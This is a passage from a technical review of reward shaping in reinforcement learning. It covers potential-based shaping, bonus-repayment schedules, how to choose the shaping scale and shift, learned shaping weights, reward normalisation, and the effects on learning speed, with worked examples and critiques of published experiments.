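which is the potential-based form with Φₜ = −Uₜ. Any bonus at all can therefore look potential-based if the potential may depend on the trajectory. The program doesn't have to know Uₜ in advance, because it only ever pays the difference, Fₜ.

The potential-based form alone doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved here. If the final potential is zero, the shaping return is −Φ₀ = U₀, the total of the bonuses, which depends on the agent's actions. Setting the final potential to zero works for an ordinary potential because the agent can't change Φ(s₀). Here the agent can change Φ₀, so the final potential has to be −U₀/γ^N to cancel U₀.

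The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. This means that the agent's later actions can't change the amount to be deducted for bonuses it has already received. Most exploration bonuses meet this requirement. Forbes and colleagues name an exception, empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a lot of influence.

The conversion also has consequences for expert-written bonuses:

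- A bonus that the agent would receive only at the end disappears. The smoothness bonus in the route example falls entirely on the last step, where PBIM removes it. To get any guidance from it, the designer has to spread it over the trip, for example as a charge for each hard brake.
- Early bonuses can produce very large repayments. In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a charge of about 600 on the last.
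- The episode has to end. In the corridor with a progress bonus of 1, an agent that shuttles forever never repays anything and collects 5.74, while one that goes straight to the goal keeps only its task return of 0.81. A time limit fixes this if the program charges the repayment when time runs out.

Forbes and colleagues also worried that positive bonuses followed by one large penalty might at first teach the agent to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before the last step, so that these adjusted bonuses and the final penalty both average about zero.

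### Choosing when to take the bonus back

The last step is only one possible time for the repayment. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalise the method to any repayment schedule. They call this generalized reward matching. The converted bonus at step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) Fᵢ m(t, i), summed from i = 0 to t.

Here m(t, i), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. The schedule has to meet two conditions:

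- The shares for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode: m(i, i) + m(i+1, i) + … + m(N−1, i) = 1 for every i.
- The program never takes back a bonus before paying it: m(t, i) = 0 whenever i > t.

To find the shaping return, multiply F′ₜ by γᵗ and add up the steps. The discount factors γᵗ and γ^(i−t) combine to γⁱ, so the total is

Σ γⁱFᵢ − Σ γⁱFᵢ × (the sum of the shares for bonus i).

Each set of shares sums to 1, so the two parts cancel and the shaping return is zero. As with PBIM, the bonuses must not depend on later actions.

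The table applies two schedules to an agent that goes straight through the corridor with a progress bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original bonus | Taken back one step later | Taken back at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| Cell 2 to the goal | 1 | −1.11 | −2.35 |
| Discounted sum | 2.71 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed delay also works when the agent shuttles forever. If the program takes back each bonus one step later, the agent never holds more than its latest bonus, whose discounted value shrinks to zero over time. Its shaping return is therefore zero even though the episode never ends.

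Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues claim that every potential-based term that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a matching term. This can't be right as stated, because a matching term always has a shaping return of zero, while the shaping return of an ordinary potential is −Φ(s₀). Their proof assumes that the program never takes back a whole bonus in the step where it gives it, but the first condition requires it to do so on the last step. The error is harmless in practice, because adding Φ(s₀) to the first reward brings the shaping return to zero, and the result can be written as a matching term.

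The bonuses have no net value over an episode, so they can guide the agent only until it learns that they are later taken away. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues argue that a longer delay before this happens makes it harder to discover and prolongs the guidance. But if the delay is too long, the agent may take a long time to stop seeking bonuses.

### The agent may need to remember what it owes

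The shaping return is zero for every trajectory, but some learning algorithms don't add up rewards over whole trajectories. Suppose an agent can turn left for a bonus of 1 or right for a task reward of 0.5. Both turns lead to the same final state, where the program takes back any bonus. Without discounting, turning left is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and turning right is worth 0.5.

A Q-learning agent that observes only the current state has a single value estimate for the last state. If it turns left half the time, that estimate settles at −0.5, the average repayment. Turning left then seems worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and turning right 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the agent prefers the wrong turn. More training doesn't help, because even if the agent always turns left and the estimate falls to −1, left still looks better by 0.5.

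The designer can prevent this by including the shaping reward still to be cancelled in the state, or by using an algorithm that learns from complete returns. The proof in *ELLA* adds the history to the state for the same reason. More generally, Bahrpeyma notes that if a potential depends on the full history and no shorter summary is enough, the invariance result has to be stated over histories. For a driving agent with a penalty for hard braking, a count of hard brakes so far may be enough if each penalty has the same discounted value. Otherwise the state should include the total still to be cancelled.

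### Tests with exploration bonuses

Both 2024 papers test the conversions on an 8 × 8 version of the key-and-door task DoorKey. The agent received a bonus of α/n for its n-th visit to a position within an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. Its recurrent network could retain information from earlier observations.

This bonus can reward an agent for delaying. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step just before the goal lowers the discounted goal reward from 1 to 0.995, a loss of 0.005. If the agent is visiting that position for the first time, waiting also earns it a bonus of 0.025/2 = 0.0125, which exceeds the loss. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.01 by waiting and gains only 0.0025.

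The table shows how many steps trained agents took per episode in these two settings, and how long training took with the larger bonus. An episode could last up to 640 steps.

| Method | Episode length, α = 0.005 | Episode length, α = 0.025 | Training steps, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | Did not learn | – |
| Uncorrected bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Taken back at the end | 37.1 | Did not learn | – |
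| Taken back at the end, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Taken back after 1 step | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| Taken back after 1 step, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

With the larger bonus, the uncorrected version led to long episodes, as calculated. Taking the bonus back after ten steps removed most of the delay and sped up learning. But normalised PBIM still took 51 steps, and unnormalised PBIM never learned the task, even though all these conversions have the same guarantee. Without normalisation, taking the bonus back after one step also failed at an intermediate setting (α = 0.02, γ = 0.995).

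The comparison appears to rest on one training run per method and setting, with 16 copies of the environment running in parallel. The significance tests therefore give little evidence of how much the results would vary between training runs. The optimal delay may differ in other tasks.

The two papers also used a cliff-walking task, in which a tabular Q-learning agent walks along a cliff edge to a goal. The agent can solve this task without a bonus, so the papers tested whether converting a novelty bonus would stop it from distracting the agent. In the first paper, agents with the uncorrected bonus or PBIM without normalisation did not reach the goal, while those with normalised PBIM matched agents trained without a bonus. In the second, agents with the uncorrected bonus eventually reached the goal but needed about 4,000 episodes to match the others, compared with about 500 for agents without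 a bonus. Only agents without a bonus and those whose bonus was taken back after one step consistently found the shortest path.

Results were less consistent on a longer cliff, where random exploration rarely finds the goal. In the first paper, agents trained with normalised PBIM scored significantly higher than agents trained without a bonus, but no method learned a stable route in the time allowed. In the second, agents without a bonus scored about 48 out of 49, as high as agents with the best converted bonuses. The cliff experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the conversions protect against a distracting bonus than that they speed up learning.

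### Redistributing the task reward

A designer can also spread the task reward over different time steps while keeping the episode's return the same, instead of adding a bonus and taking it back. Bahrpeyma calls this reward redistribution and treats it separately from shaping. One application takes a single score for a language model's whole answer and divides it among the answer's words or word fragments.

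In the corridor, the straight run earns a reward of 1 at the goal, worth 0.81 at the start. The program could instead give rewards of 0.27, 0.3 and 0.333 on the three steps, each worth 0.27 at the start. It can do this only after the agent reaches the goal. If it gave the first two rewards before then, it would have to subtract them whenever the agent later failed.

The difference between the redistributed and original rewards has a return of zero on every trajectory, so the argument for equal shaping returns also applies here. However, the designer has to conserve the discounted return. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on its eleventh step and another gives 0.6 on its third. At γ = 0.9, their discounted returns are about 0.35 and 0.49, so the shorter route is better. If the program moves each reward to the first step without changing its size, the returns become 1 and 0.6, and the longer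 route becomes optimal.

Bahrpeyma also distinguishes redistribution from relabelling, in which the program changes the goal after an attempt and recomputes the rewards. If a car meant to park in space 12 ends up in space 14, the program can store the attempt as a success at parking in space 14. The agent can learn from this, but the new rewards don't generally add up to the original return, so the guarantee for redistribution doesn't cover them.

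## How is the scale of the shaping term chosen?

How the scale is chosen depends on whether the shaping term is potential-based. A potential-based term leaves the optimal policy unchanged at any scale, so the scale affects only how the agent learns. Any other term can change the optimal policy once its scale passes some limit, and designers rarely know that limit in advance. Some methods therefore adjust the scale during training.

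### A potential works like a set of starting values

According to Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial Q-values, so the potential's scale sets the size of that addition. Suppose two tabular Q-learning agents use the same learning rate α and learn from the same transitions. The first starts with estimates Q₁ and receives the shaped reward. The second starts with Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Under the equivalence, Q₂ = Q₁ + Φ after every update.

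It holds at the start. Suppose it holds just before a transition from s to s′ with task reward r. The second agent's error, the gap between its target and its current estimate, is

r + γ max Q₂(s′, a′) − Q₂(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a).

The right-hand side is the first agent's error on the shaped reward. Both agents change their estimate by α times the same error, so their tables still differ by Φ(s).

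The proof assumes that the two agents see the same transitions. Given the same random draws, they do if their choice of action depends only on the differences between action values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every value leaves those differences unchanged. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection all meet this condition, but a rule that explores whenever the best estimate is below 0.5 does not. The potential must also stay fixed during training. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and related methods, and suggests that designers who store values in a table should initialize it with the potential instead of using shaping rewards.

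### Scale as the size of a guess

The scale therefore sets the size of the agent's initial guesses. Suppose an action's true value is 1, the potential of its state is also 1, and every estimate starts at zero. At a scale of 1, the guess is right. At a scale of 2 it is too high by 1, and at a scale of 11 it is too high by 10.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed target, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error. An error of 1 takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1, and an error of 10 takes 44. Those 22 extra visits per action are tolerable in a small table but slow learning considerably in a large one. Most targets aren't fixed, since they include the estimate for the next state, which is also wrong at first, so learning usually takes more visits than this.

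It also matters whether the starting values are too low or too high. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because whatever the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to something new.

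Some algorithms have no action values to initialise. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping leaves the average adjustment unchanged but can make individual adjustments noisier. From any state s onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), which doesn't depend on the agent's next action, so their effect on the adjustment averages to zero.

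A small example shows how much the scale matters. An agent chooses with equal probability between two exits, worth 1 and 0.8, and a single number θ controls its preference for the first. The adjustment to θ is half the return if the agent takes the first exit and minus half the return if it takes the second.

| Potential of the state | Adjustment after exit 1 | Adjustment after exit 2 | Average |
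|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 90 | −44.5 | 44.6 | 0.05 |

A potential equal to the average return removes the noise completely. Multiplying that potential by 100 obscures the signal, although the optimal policy is the same in all three rows.

### Adding a constant to the potential

A designer can also shift a potential by adding the same constant to its value at every non-terminal state. Müller and Kudenko show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this shift can determine whether the agent learns in the time available.

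They look at the first update. Every estimate starts at the same value, Q_init, so after a shaped reward R′ the target is R′ + γQ_init. The estimate rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q_init.

For the potential to guide the agent, steps towards higher potential should pass this test and other steps should fail it. Let r be the task reward for an ordinary step. A good step then needs

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init.

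This can fail even when the potential is sensible. In the earlier car park example, driving 2 metres closer to the space earned a shaping reward of 0.0138. If the task reward is −1 per step and Q_init is 0, the total is about −0.99. The estimate for the good move falls, so the agent tries something else next time.

A larger scale doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying the potential by 100 would make the total positive, at 0.38, but the agent would then lose nearly 100 in shaping when it entered the space, because the potential there is zero. Müller and Kudenko turn this into a bound. If reaching the goal should pass the test and every other way of ending an episode should fail it, the potential of a state next to the end must satisfy

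r − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q_init,

where r_goal is the task reward for reaching the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and Q_init = 0, the potential has to lie between 0 and 1. The corridor's potentials of 0, 1 and 2 break this rule. Finishing from cell 2 earned a net reward of −1, so the agent's first success makes finishing look worse. Any scale below 0.5 avoids that. With a reward of −1 on every step, including the last, no potential satisfies the bound.

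Their remedy is to subtract b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward for each step between such states. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r,

which cancels both the starting value and the ordinary task reward, so that only the potential determines whether an early estimate rises or falls. Wiewiora's equivalence gives another way to read the formula. The shifted potential plus Q_init comes to Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), and r/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving r forever. The agent starts out expecting the ordinary reward to continue indefinitely, with Φ as a correction.

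Terminal potentials stay at zero, so, as Bahrpeyma points out, the shift applies only to non-terminal states and changes the shaping reward for ending an episode. With a task reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the non-terminal potentials fall by 20, and every transition that ends an episode earns a shaping reward of about 20. The optimal policy is still the same, but any ending looks attractive to the agent early in training.

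### What shifted potentials did in experiments

Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid world with tabular Q-learning, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the b given by the formula was, for each starting value, the only one tested with which the agents found the optimal route within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of −1, the formula's b was again the only one that helped, but results varied across the five runs. Some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning to the state where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the program assigned that state a potential of zero and so gave the large ending reward there. If the time limit is only a convenience, keeping the usual potential at the cut-off avoids this.

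Even with the ideal potential, learning speed depends on the starting values. With Φ = V* on a 25 × 25 grid, agents that started at −1 or 1 didn't settle within 100,000 steps, while those that started at 0 learned quickly. The paper reports 0.01 as the best starting value and explains that the start should lie just below the value of the optimal actions. Since those actions have a shaped value of zero, this explanation fits −0.01 better.

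The researchers then used DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting:

- In Cart Pole the agent earns 1 for every step it balances the pole, so the formula gives b close to −1. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than agents without shaping. With b above zero they barely learned at all.
- In Mountain Car the agent loses 1 per step until it gets its car up a hill, so b should be close to 1. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

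The sign of b mattered in both tasks, but its exact size made little difference in Cart Pole. This helps because a network's starting values vary between states and change before the agent has visited most of those states.

A related problem is that small steps towards the goal can have a negative shaping reward, and neither scaling nor shifting the potential fixes this. Because of discounting, standing still has a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ(s), so a step that raises the potential by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ is penalised. In the car park, at a potential of 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.006, or 60 centimetres, so a car that creeps towards its space by 50 centimetres per step is penalised. Scaling the potential doesn't change this distance, because it multiplies the step's gain in potential and the threshold by the same factor. Müller and Kudenko use an exponential potential such as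 32^Φ(s), which makes the threshold about 0.003, or 30 centimetres, wherever the car is.

### The limit for terms that are not potentials

For any other shaping term the scale affects which policy is best. Let J* be the task return of the optimal policy and F* its shaping return at a scale of 1, and let J and F be the same quantities for some alternative. At a scale of k, the optimal policy stays ahead if

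J* + kF* > J + kF.

If the alternative collects no more shaping than the optimal policy, this is true for every positive k. Otherwise it requires

k < (J* − J) / (F − F*).

For every alternative policy and starting state, the scale has to be smaller than the task return lost by switching from the optimal policy, divided by the shaping return gained. With potential-based shaping, the gain is always zero, so the scale has no limit. If two policies are both optimal for the task but collect different amounts of shaping, the limit is zero, because any bonus would make one better than the other.

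The corridor is small enough to work this out. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same cell has eight possible forms, which produce four different behaviours from cell 0. With the progress bonus of 1 for each step to the right:

| Behaviour | Task return | Shaping return | Limit on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.71 | – |
| Stay in cell 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
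| Shuttle between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 5.26 | 0.81 / 2.55 ≈ 0.317 |
| Shuttle between cells 1 and 2 | 0 | 5.74 | 0.81 / 3.03 ≈ 0.268 |

The smallest limit applies, so the bonus must stay below about 0.268. This matches the earlier threshold for taking one extra lap before finishing, and starting from cell 1 or 2 gives the same limit.

### Why designers rarely know the limit

The formula contains J*, the return of the policy that the designer is training the agent to find, and it covers every alternative policy. A 20 × 20 grid with four actions has more than 10²⁴⁰ policies of the kind in the table. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve the task with and without the bonus instead of listing these policies, but then doesn't need to train an agent.

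A cruder limit can be calculated with less information. If every alternative loses at least Δ in task return and no two policies' shaping returns differ by more than W, then any scale below Δ/W is safe. In the corridor, Δ is 0.81 and a bonus between 0 and 1 per step can add up to at most 10, so any scale below 0.081 is safe. This limit is less than a third of the true one, and the gap can be far larger in a long task with a discount factor near 1. *ELLA* uses this kind of cautious limit for its subtask bonus.

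Designers usually rely on trial runs to choose the scale. If the agent visibly collects bonuses instead of doing the task, the scale is too large. Even if no trial agent does this, the scale may still be unsafe, because a better-trained agent might find a loop that the trial agents missed.

The usable range of scales can be narrow. Gupta and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with a task reward for moving forward and a shaping term that penalised the torque on its joints. At the standard weight, the ordinary algorithms learned to run. When the researchers multiplied the penalty by four, the same algorithms made no progress. The result doesn't show whether the larger penalty changed the optimal policy or only made it harder to find, but either is a problem for the designer.

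### Potentials that follow the agent's own estimates

One way to avoid choosing the size of a potential by hand is to derive it from the agent's current estimates. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk and colleagues set

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over actions and η is a single number that the designer tunes. If the estimates settle, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times V*. (The theorem as printed gives V*/(1 + η), but the proof gives the version here, which is correctly zero when η is zero.) The gaps between actions are then the same as under the task reward, so the best action is too. At η = 2 the agent ends up with two-thirds of the ideal potential.

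The estimates provably converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 the upper limit is about 0.005, or a potential of half a percent of V*. The proof therefore covers only very weak positive shaping, while the best results came at η ≈ 2, about 400 times the limit.

A one-step task suggests that larger values of η can work partly because each update changes the estimate only slightly. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The theorem assumes that each update replaces the old estimate completely, so the new estimate is 1 − (η × old estimate). At η = 2, the estimates run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverge. With the same η and a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves the estimate 30% of the way towards 1/3, where it settles.

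In the same example, the estimate moves by 30% per update although the learning rate is 0.1. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple method that learns state values, their shaping is equivalent to dividing the task reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. Some of the benefit of a well-chosen η in the experiments could therefore come from a better learning rate.

The method was tested with DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each of seven values of η. With the best nonzero η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled in five, and fell in six. Choosing the best of six nonzero values after seeing the scores favours the method. Using one η for all games reduces this bias, and the median score still rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. Negative values of η, which the proof allows down to −1, did worse than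 even η = 10.

### Learning the weights from the task reward

Other methods accept any shaping term and learn how much of it to use. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the agent the reward

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where f is the expert's term and z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions and can be negative. Training has two levels. The lower level improves the policy on this combined reward. The upper level changes the weights so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

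The hard part is predicting how a change in the weights will change the policy. One of the method's three versions gives the weights to the policy as an input, so the program can calculate the effect directly. The second calculates the effect through the latest policy update, and the third also includes the effects of earlier updates. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two exits, worth 1 and 0.8, and the expert's bonus is on the exit worth 0.8. Raising the bonus's weight would make the agent choose that exit more often and lower the task return, so the program reduces the weight.

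Hu and colleagues tested this on cart-pole, with episodes of up to 200 steps and 20 runs per method. When the bonus rewarded pushing in the direction of the pole's lean, the learned weights stayed positive, and two methods raised them from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8 in one version of the task. When the expert instead penalised the agent for straightening the pole, adding the term directly kept performance low throughout training, as did the 2015 conversion by Harutyunyan and colleagues. The two methods that trace policy updates learned negative weights and balanced the pole for about 180 steps. This is a favourable test because the advice was consistently wrong, so a negative weight was enough to make it useful.

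A single learned weight for the whole task did even better than separate weights in both of these tests. It did worse only when the advice was helpful when the pole leaned one way and harmful when it leaned the other. A single weight is therefore probably the better choice when the advice is about equally good everywhere.

Gupta and colleagues also learn a blend, but they assume that the policy has finished training before each change to the blend. The policy's average adjustment is then zero, and the program can calculate how the policy would have to change to keep that average at zero if the blend's weights were slightly different. The method also learns the discount factor used in training. A small penalty λ on high discount factors favours rewards that give immediate feedback.

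The table compares this with two simpler uses of the expert's term. Cart-pole scores are the number of steps the pole stays balanced, out of 500. Mountain Car scores run from 0 to about 1.

| Use of the expert's term | Cart-pole, good advice | Cart-pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blend | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
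| As a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expert advice in the cart-pole experiments in the last row concerned actions. The researchers used it as an action potential but did not add it back when the agent chose an action. The corridor example for look-ahead advice showed that such an agent does the opposite of what the expert recommends, which is consistent with the cart-pole scores of 9 with good advice and 500 with bad advice. These two scores are therefore weak evidence against shaping with potentials that depend only on the state.

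Learned weights come with no proof of policy invariance. Bahrpeyma draws the distinction clearly: selecting a reward by the task performance it produces isn't the same as preserving the optimal policy. Three things could go wrong:

- The program follows approximate gradients, so it can stop at weights that are only locally best. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the lower level converges.
- The penalty on the discount factor can favour a slightly worse policy. Even a perfect search could give up task return of up to λ.
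- If the agent never receives any task reward, the upper level has nothing to measure. Gupta and colleagues begin with a period of direct addition, which helps only if the expert's term leads the agent to some task reward.

PIES also changes the weight during training, but on a fixed schedule that takes it to zero.

### How automatic normalisation changes the scale

Many training programs rescale rewards automatically, for example by dividing them by a running estimate of their standard deviation. Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can change the relative scale of the task reward and the shaping term. Dividing both by the same fixed number avoids this, but programs often rescale rewards in more complicated ways.

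When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the divisor changes during training. Before the agent first reaches the goal, it receives only shaping rewards. Doubling their scale doubles the divisor, so the rewards after division stay the same. Suppose the shaping rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the goal is worth 1. After division, the shaping rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the first goal reward is 100. If the program also caps rewards at 10, the goal reward loses nine-tenths of its value relative to the shaping term.

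Capping the combined reward can also break the guarantee that a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and whether it does can depend on the potential's scale. Suppose the designer triples the corridor's potentials to 0, 3 and 6, which is harmless by itself, and the program then limits each combined reward to between −1 and 1. Going straight to the goal now brings rewards of 1, 1 and −1, for a return of 1.09. Shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever brings 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, for a return of 1.47. At the original scale, the cap changes one reward slightly and going straight to the goal remains best.

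Some programs also subtract the average reward. If rewards are mostly negative, this adds a constant bonus to every step, and the best policy can then be to never finish, as in the earlier corridor example.

To avoid these effects, a designer can normalise or cap the task reward before adding the potential, though a cap may still change the task. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two components separately, which also shows how large the shaping term is compared with the task reward at each stage of training.

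## Does policy-invariant shaping speed up learning?

Policy-invariant shaping often speeds up learning, but an unsuitable potential can slow or stop it. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues attribute the effect on speed to the quality of the potential, which depends on the expert's idea and its scale. They add that finding a good combination takes trial runs, which use up some of the experience that shaping was supposed to save. Some learning algorithms also cancel most of a potential's effect.

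### The gridworld experiments of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell first tested potentials on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent loses 1 per step, and there is no discounting. An attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* explain how they estimated V*. Trying to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, so they used

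Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8,

where the Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical squares. On a 10 × 10 grid the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −22.5, the estimated cost of the whole trip. Away from the edges, trying to move towards the goal now earns an average shaped reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and trying to move away earns −1 − 1 = −2. The agent can tell the two apart after a few tries instead of having to compare whole trips.

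They also tried halving this potential, which makes it a poor estimate of V*. The two averages are then −0.5 and −1.5, so the immediate difference is half as large. Agents still learned faster with the halved potential than without shaping.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The simpler of two potentials was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

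where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. It is constant between flags, so the agent gets no shaping reward until it finds the next one. This potential and a more finely tuned one both sped up learning.

These grids were favourable tests of shaping because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the Manhattan distance is exactly the length of the shortest path when there are no walls. Most later studies of learning speed have also used gridworlds or systems with few variables, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*.

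### The reward horizon

The flag potential shortens the wait for feedback from the whole task to one stage of it. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this wait with the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to see which action is best. They define it over the critical region, the set of states that an optimal policy can visit. The reward horizon is H if two conditions hold there:

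- An agent that maximises its reward over only the next H steps chooses the optimal first action.
- The best H-step policy beats its closest competitor by a margin that isn't too small compared with the noise in their returns.

The second condition limits how many tries the agent needs. To be 95% sure of picking the better of two policies, it has to try each about

2.7 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

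times, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average returns and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 1, a margin of 0.2 takes about 135 tries of each policy and a margin of 0.1 takes about 541.

Laud and DeJong's algorithm tries every H-step policy from a state until the best first action is clear, fixes that action, and continues from there. They prove that its learning time is polynomial in the size of the critical region and doesn't depend on the total number of states. But the learning time is exponential in H. With four actions and deterministic moves, there are 4 action sequences to compare at H = 1, 1,024 at H = 5, and more than a million at H = 10.

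In the corridor, the task reward alone gives a reward horizon of 3, because an agent in cell 0 gets no reward within two steps. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, the horizon is 1, because going right earns the higher immediate reward in every cell. This holds even in cell 2, where finishing earns −1 and turning back earns −1.1.

More generally, a potential adds γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) to the reward over the next H steps, so an agent that looks H steps ahead treats Φ as an estimate of the reward after that. A short look ahead is enough if Φ ranks the states within reach well enough, but if Φ ranks them badly, the agent has to look further ahead than it would without shaping.

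To test the effect of delay, Laud and DeJong trained a simulated two-legged walker with Q-learning. Each episode lasted about 30 actions, and the program gave the walker the average of an expert's shaping signal after every action, every five actions or every fifteen. The table shows the number of episodes before the walker averaged at least 11 metres, based on ten runs per setting.

| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
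|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The walker learned faster with less delay, but the experiment also changed the amount of shaping. When the walker receives one averaged signal every five actions, it gets only a fifth of the total it would get from a signal after every action. The paper also doesn't present the signal as potential-based, so the result is evidence about feedback in general.

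### Lowering the discount factor

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) recommends rewards that create a large gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others, and that keep the horizon short. Potential-based shaping can't widen the gap, because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. It can shorten the horizon, but an ordinary algorithm may not take advantage of this.

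Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection. Even if Φ = V*, so that the next reward identifies the best action, an algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps trying to estimate returns over about 100 steps. They therefore change the discount factor as well as the reward. Given an expert's guess h(s) at V*, the agent trains with

reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ.

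The mixing coefficient λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on its own experience of later rewards. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original task, while at λ = 0 it considers only the next reward and the guess for the next state. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the discount factor is 0.495, so the agent looks about two steps ahead.

This is closely related to potential-based shaping, since

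r + γh(s′) − h(s) = [r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)] + [λγh(s′) − h(s)].

The last bracket is a potential-based term for the lower discount factor λγ. The method therefore has the same optimal policies as the usual shaped reward with λγ in place of γ.

Reducing the discount factor gives up policy invariance. Suppose the guesses for the corridor's cells are 0, 3 and 6, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged if used as a potential. At λ = 0, finishing from cell 2 is worth 1, but turning back is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Cheng and colleagues therefore increase λ during training, so that the agent eventually optimises the original return.

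A chain of ten states illustrates what makes a good guess. The agent starts near a small reward on its left, but the best policy is to go right, which brings a penalty at first. Halving the discount factor without a guess makes the agent shortsighted. Using the shortsighted policy's value function as the guess doesn't help at λ = 0.5. The value function of a policy that moves at random does help, because it rises and falls in the same places as V*, although that policy earns even less reward from the starting state. Ranking the states correctly can therefore matter more than estimating their values accurately.

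### Avoiding parts of the environment

An expert's estimate can also spare the agent from exploring some states. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, assume that the expert supplies an estimate Ṽ with

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state. The number β, which is at least 1, measures how far the estimate can fall short. They modify UCBVI, an algorithm for episodes of fixed length that adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. In their version, the bonus after N tries is roughly proportional to βṼ/√N, and no state's estimated value can exceed βṼ(s).

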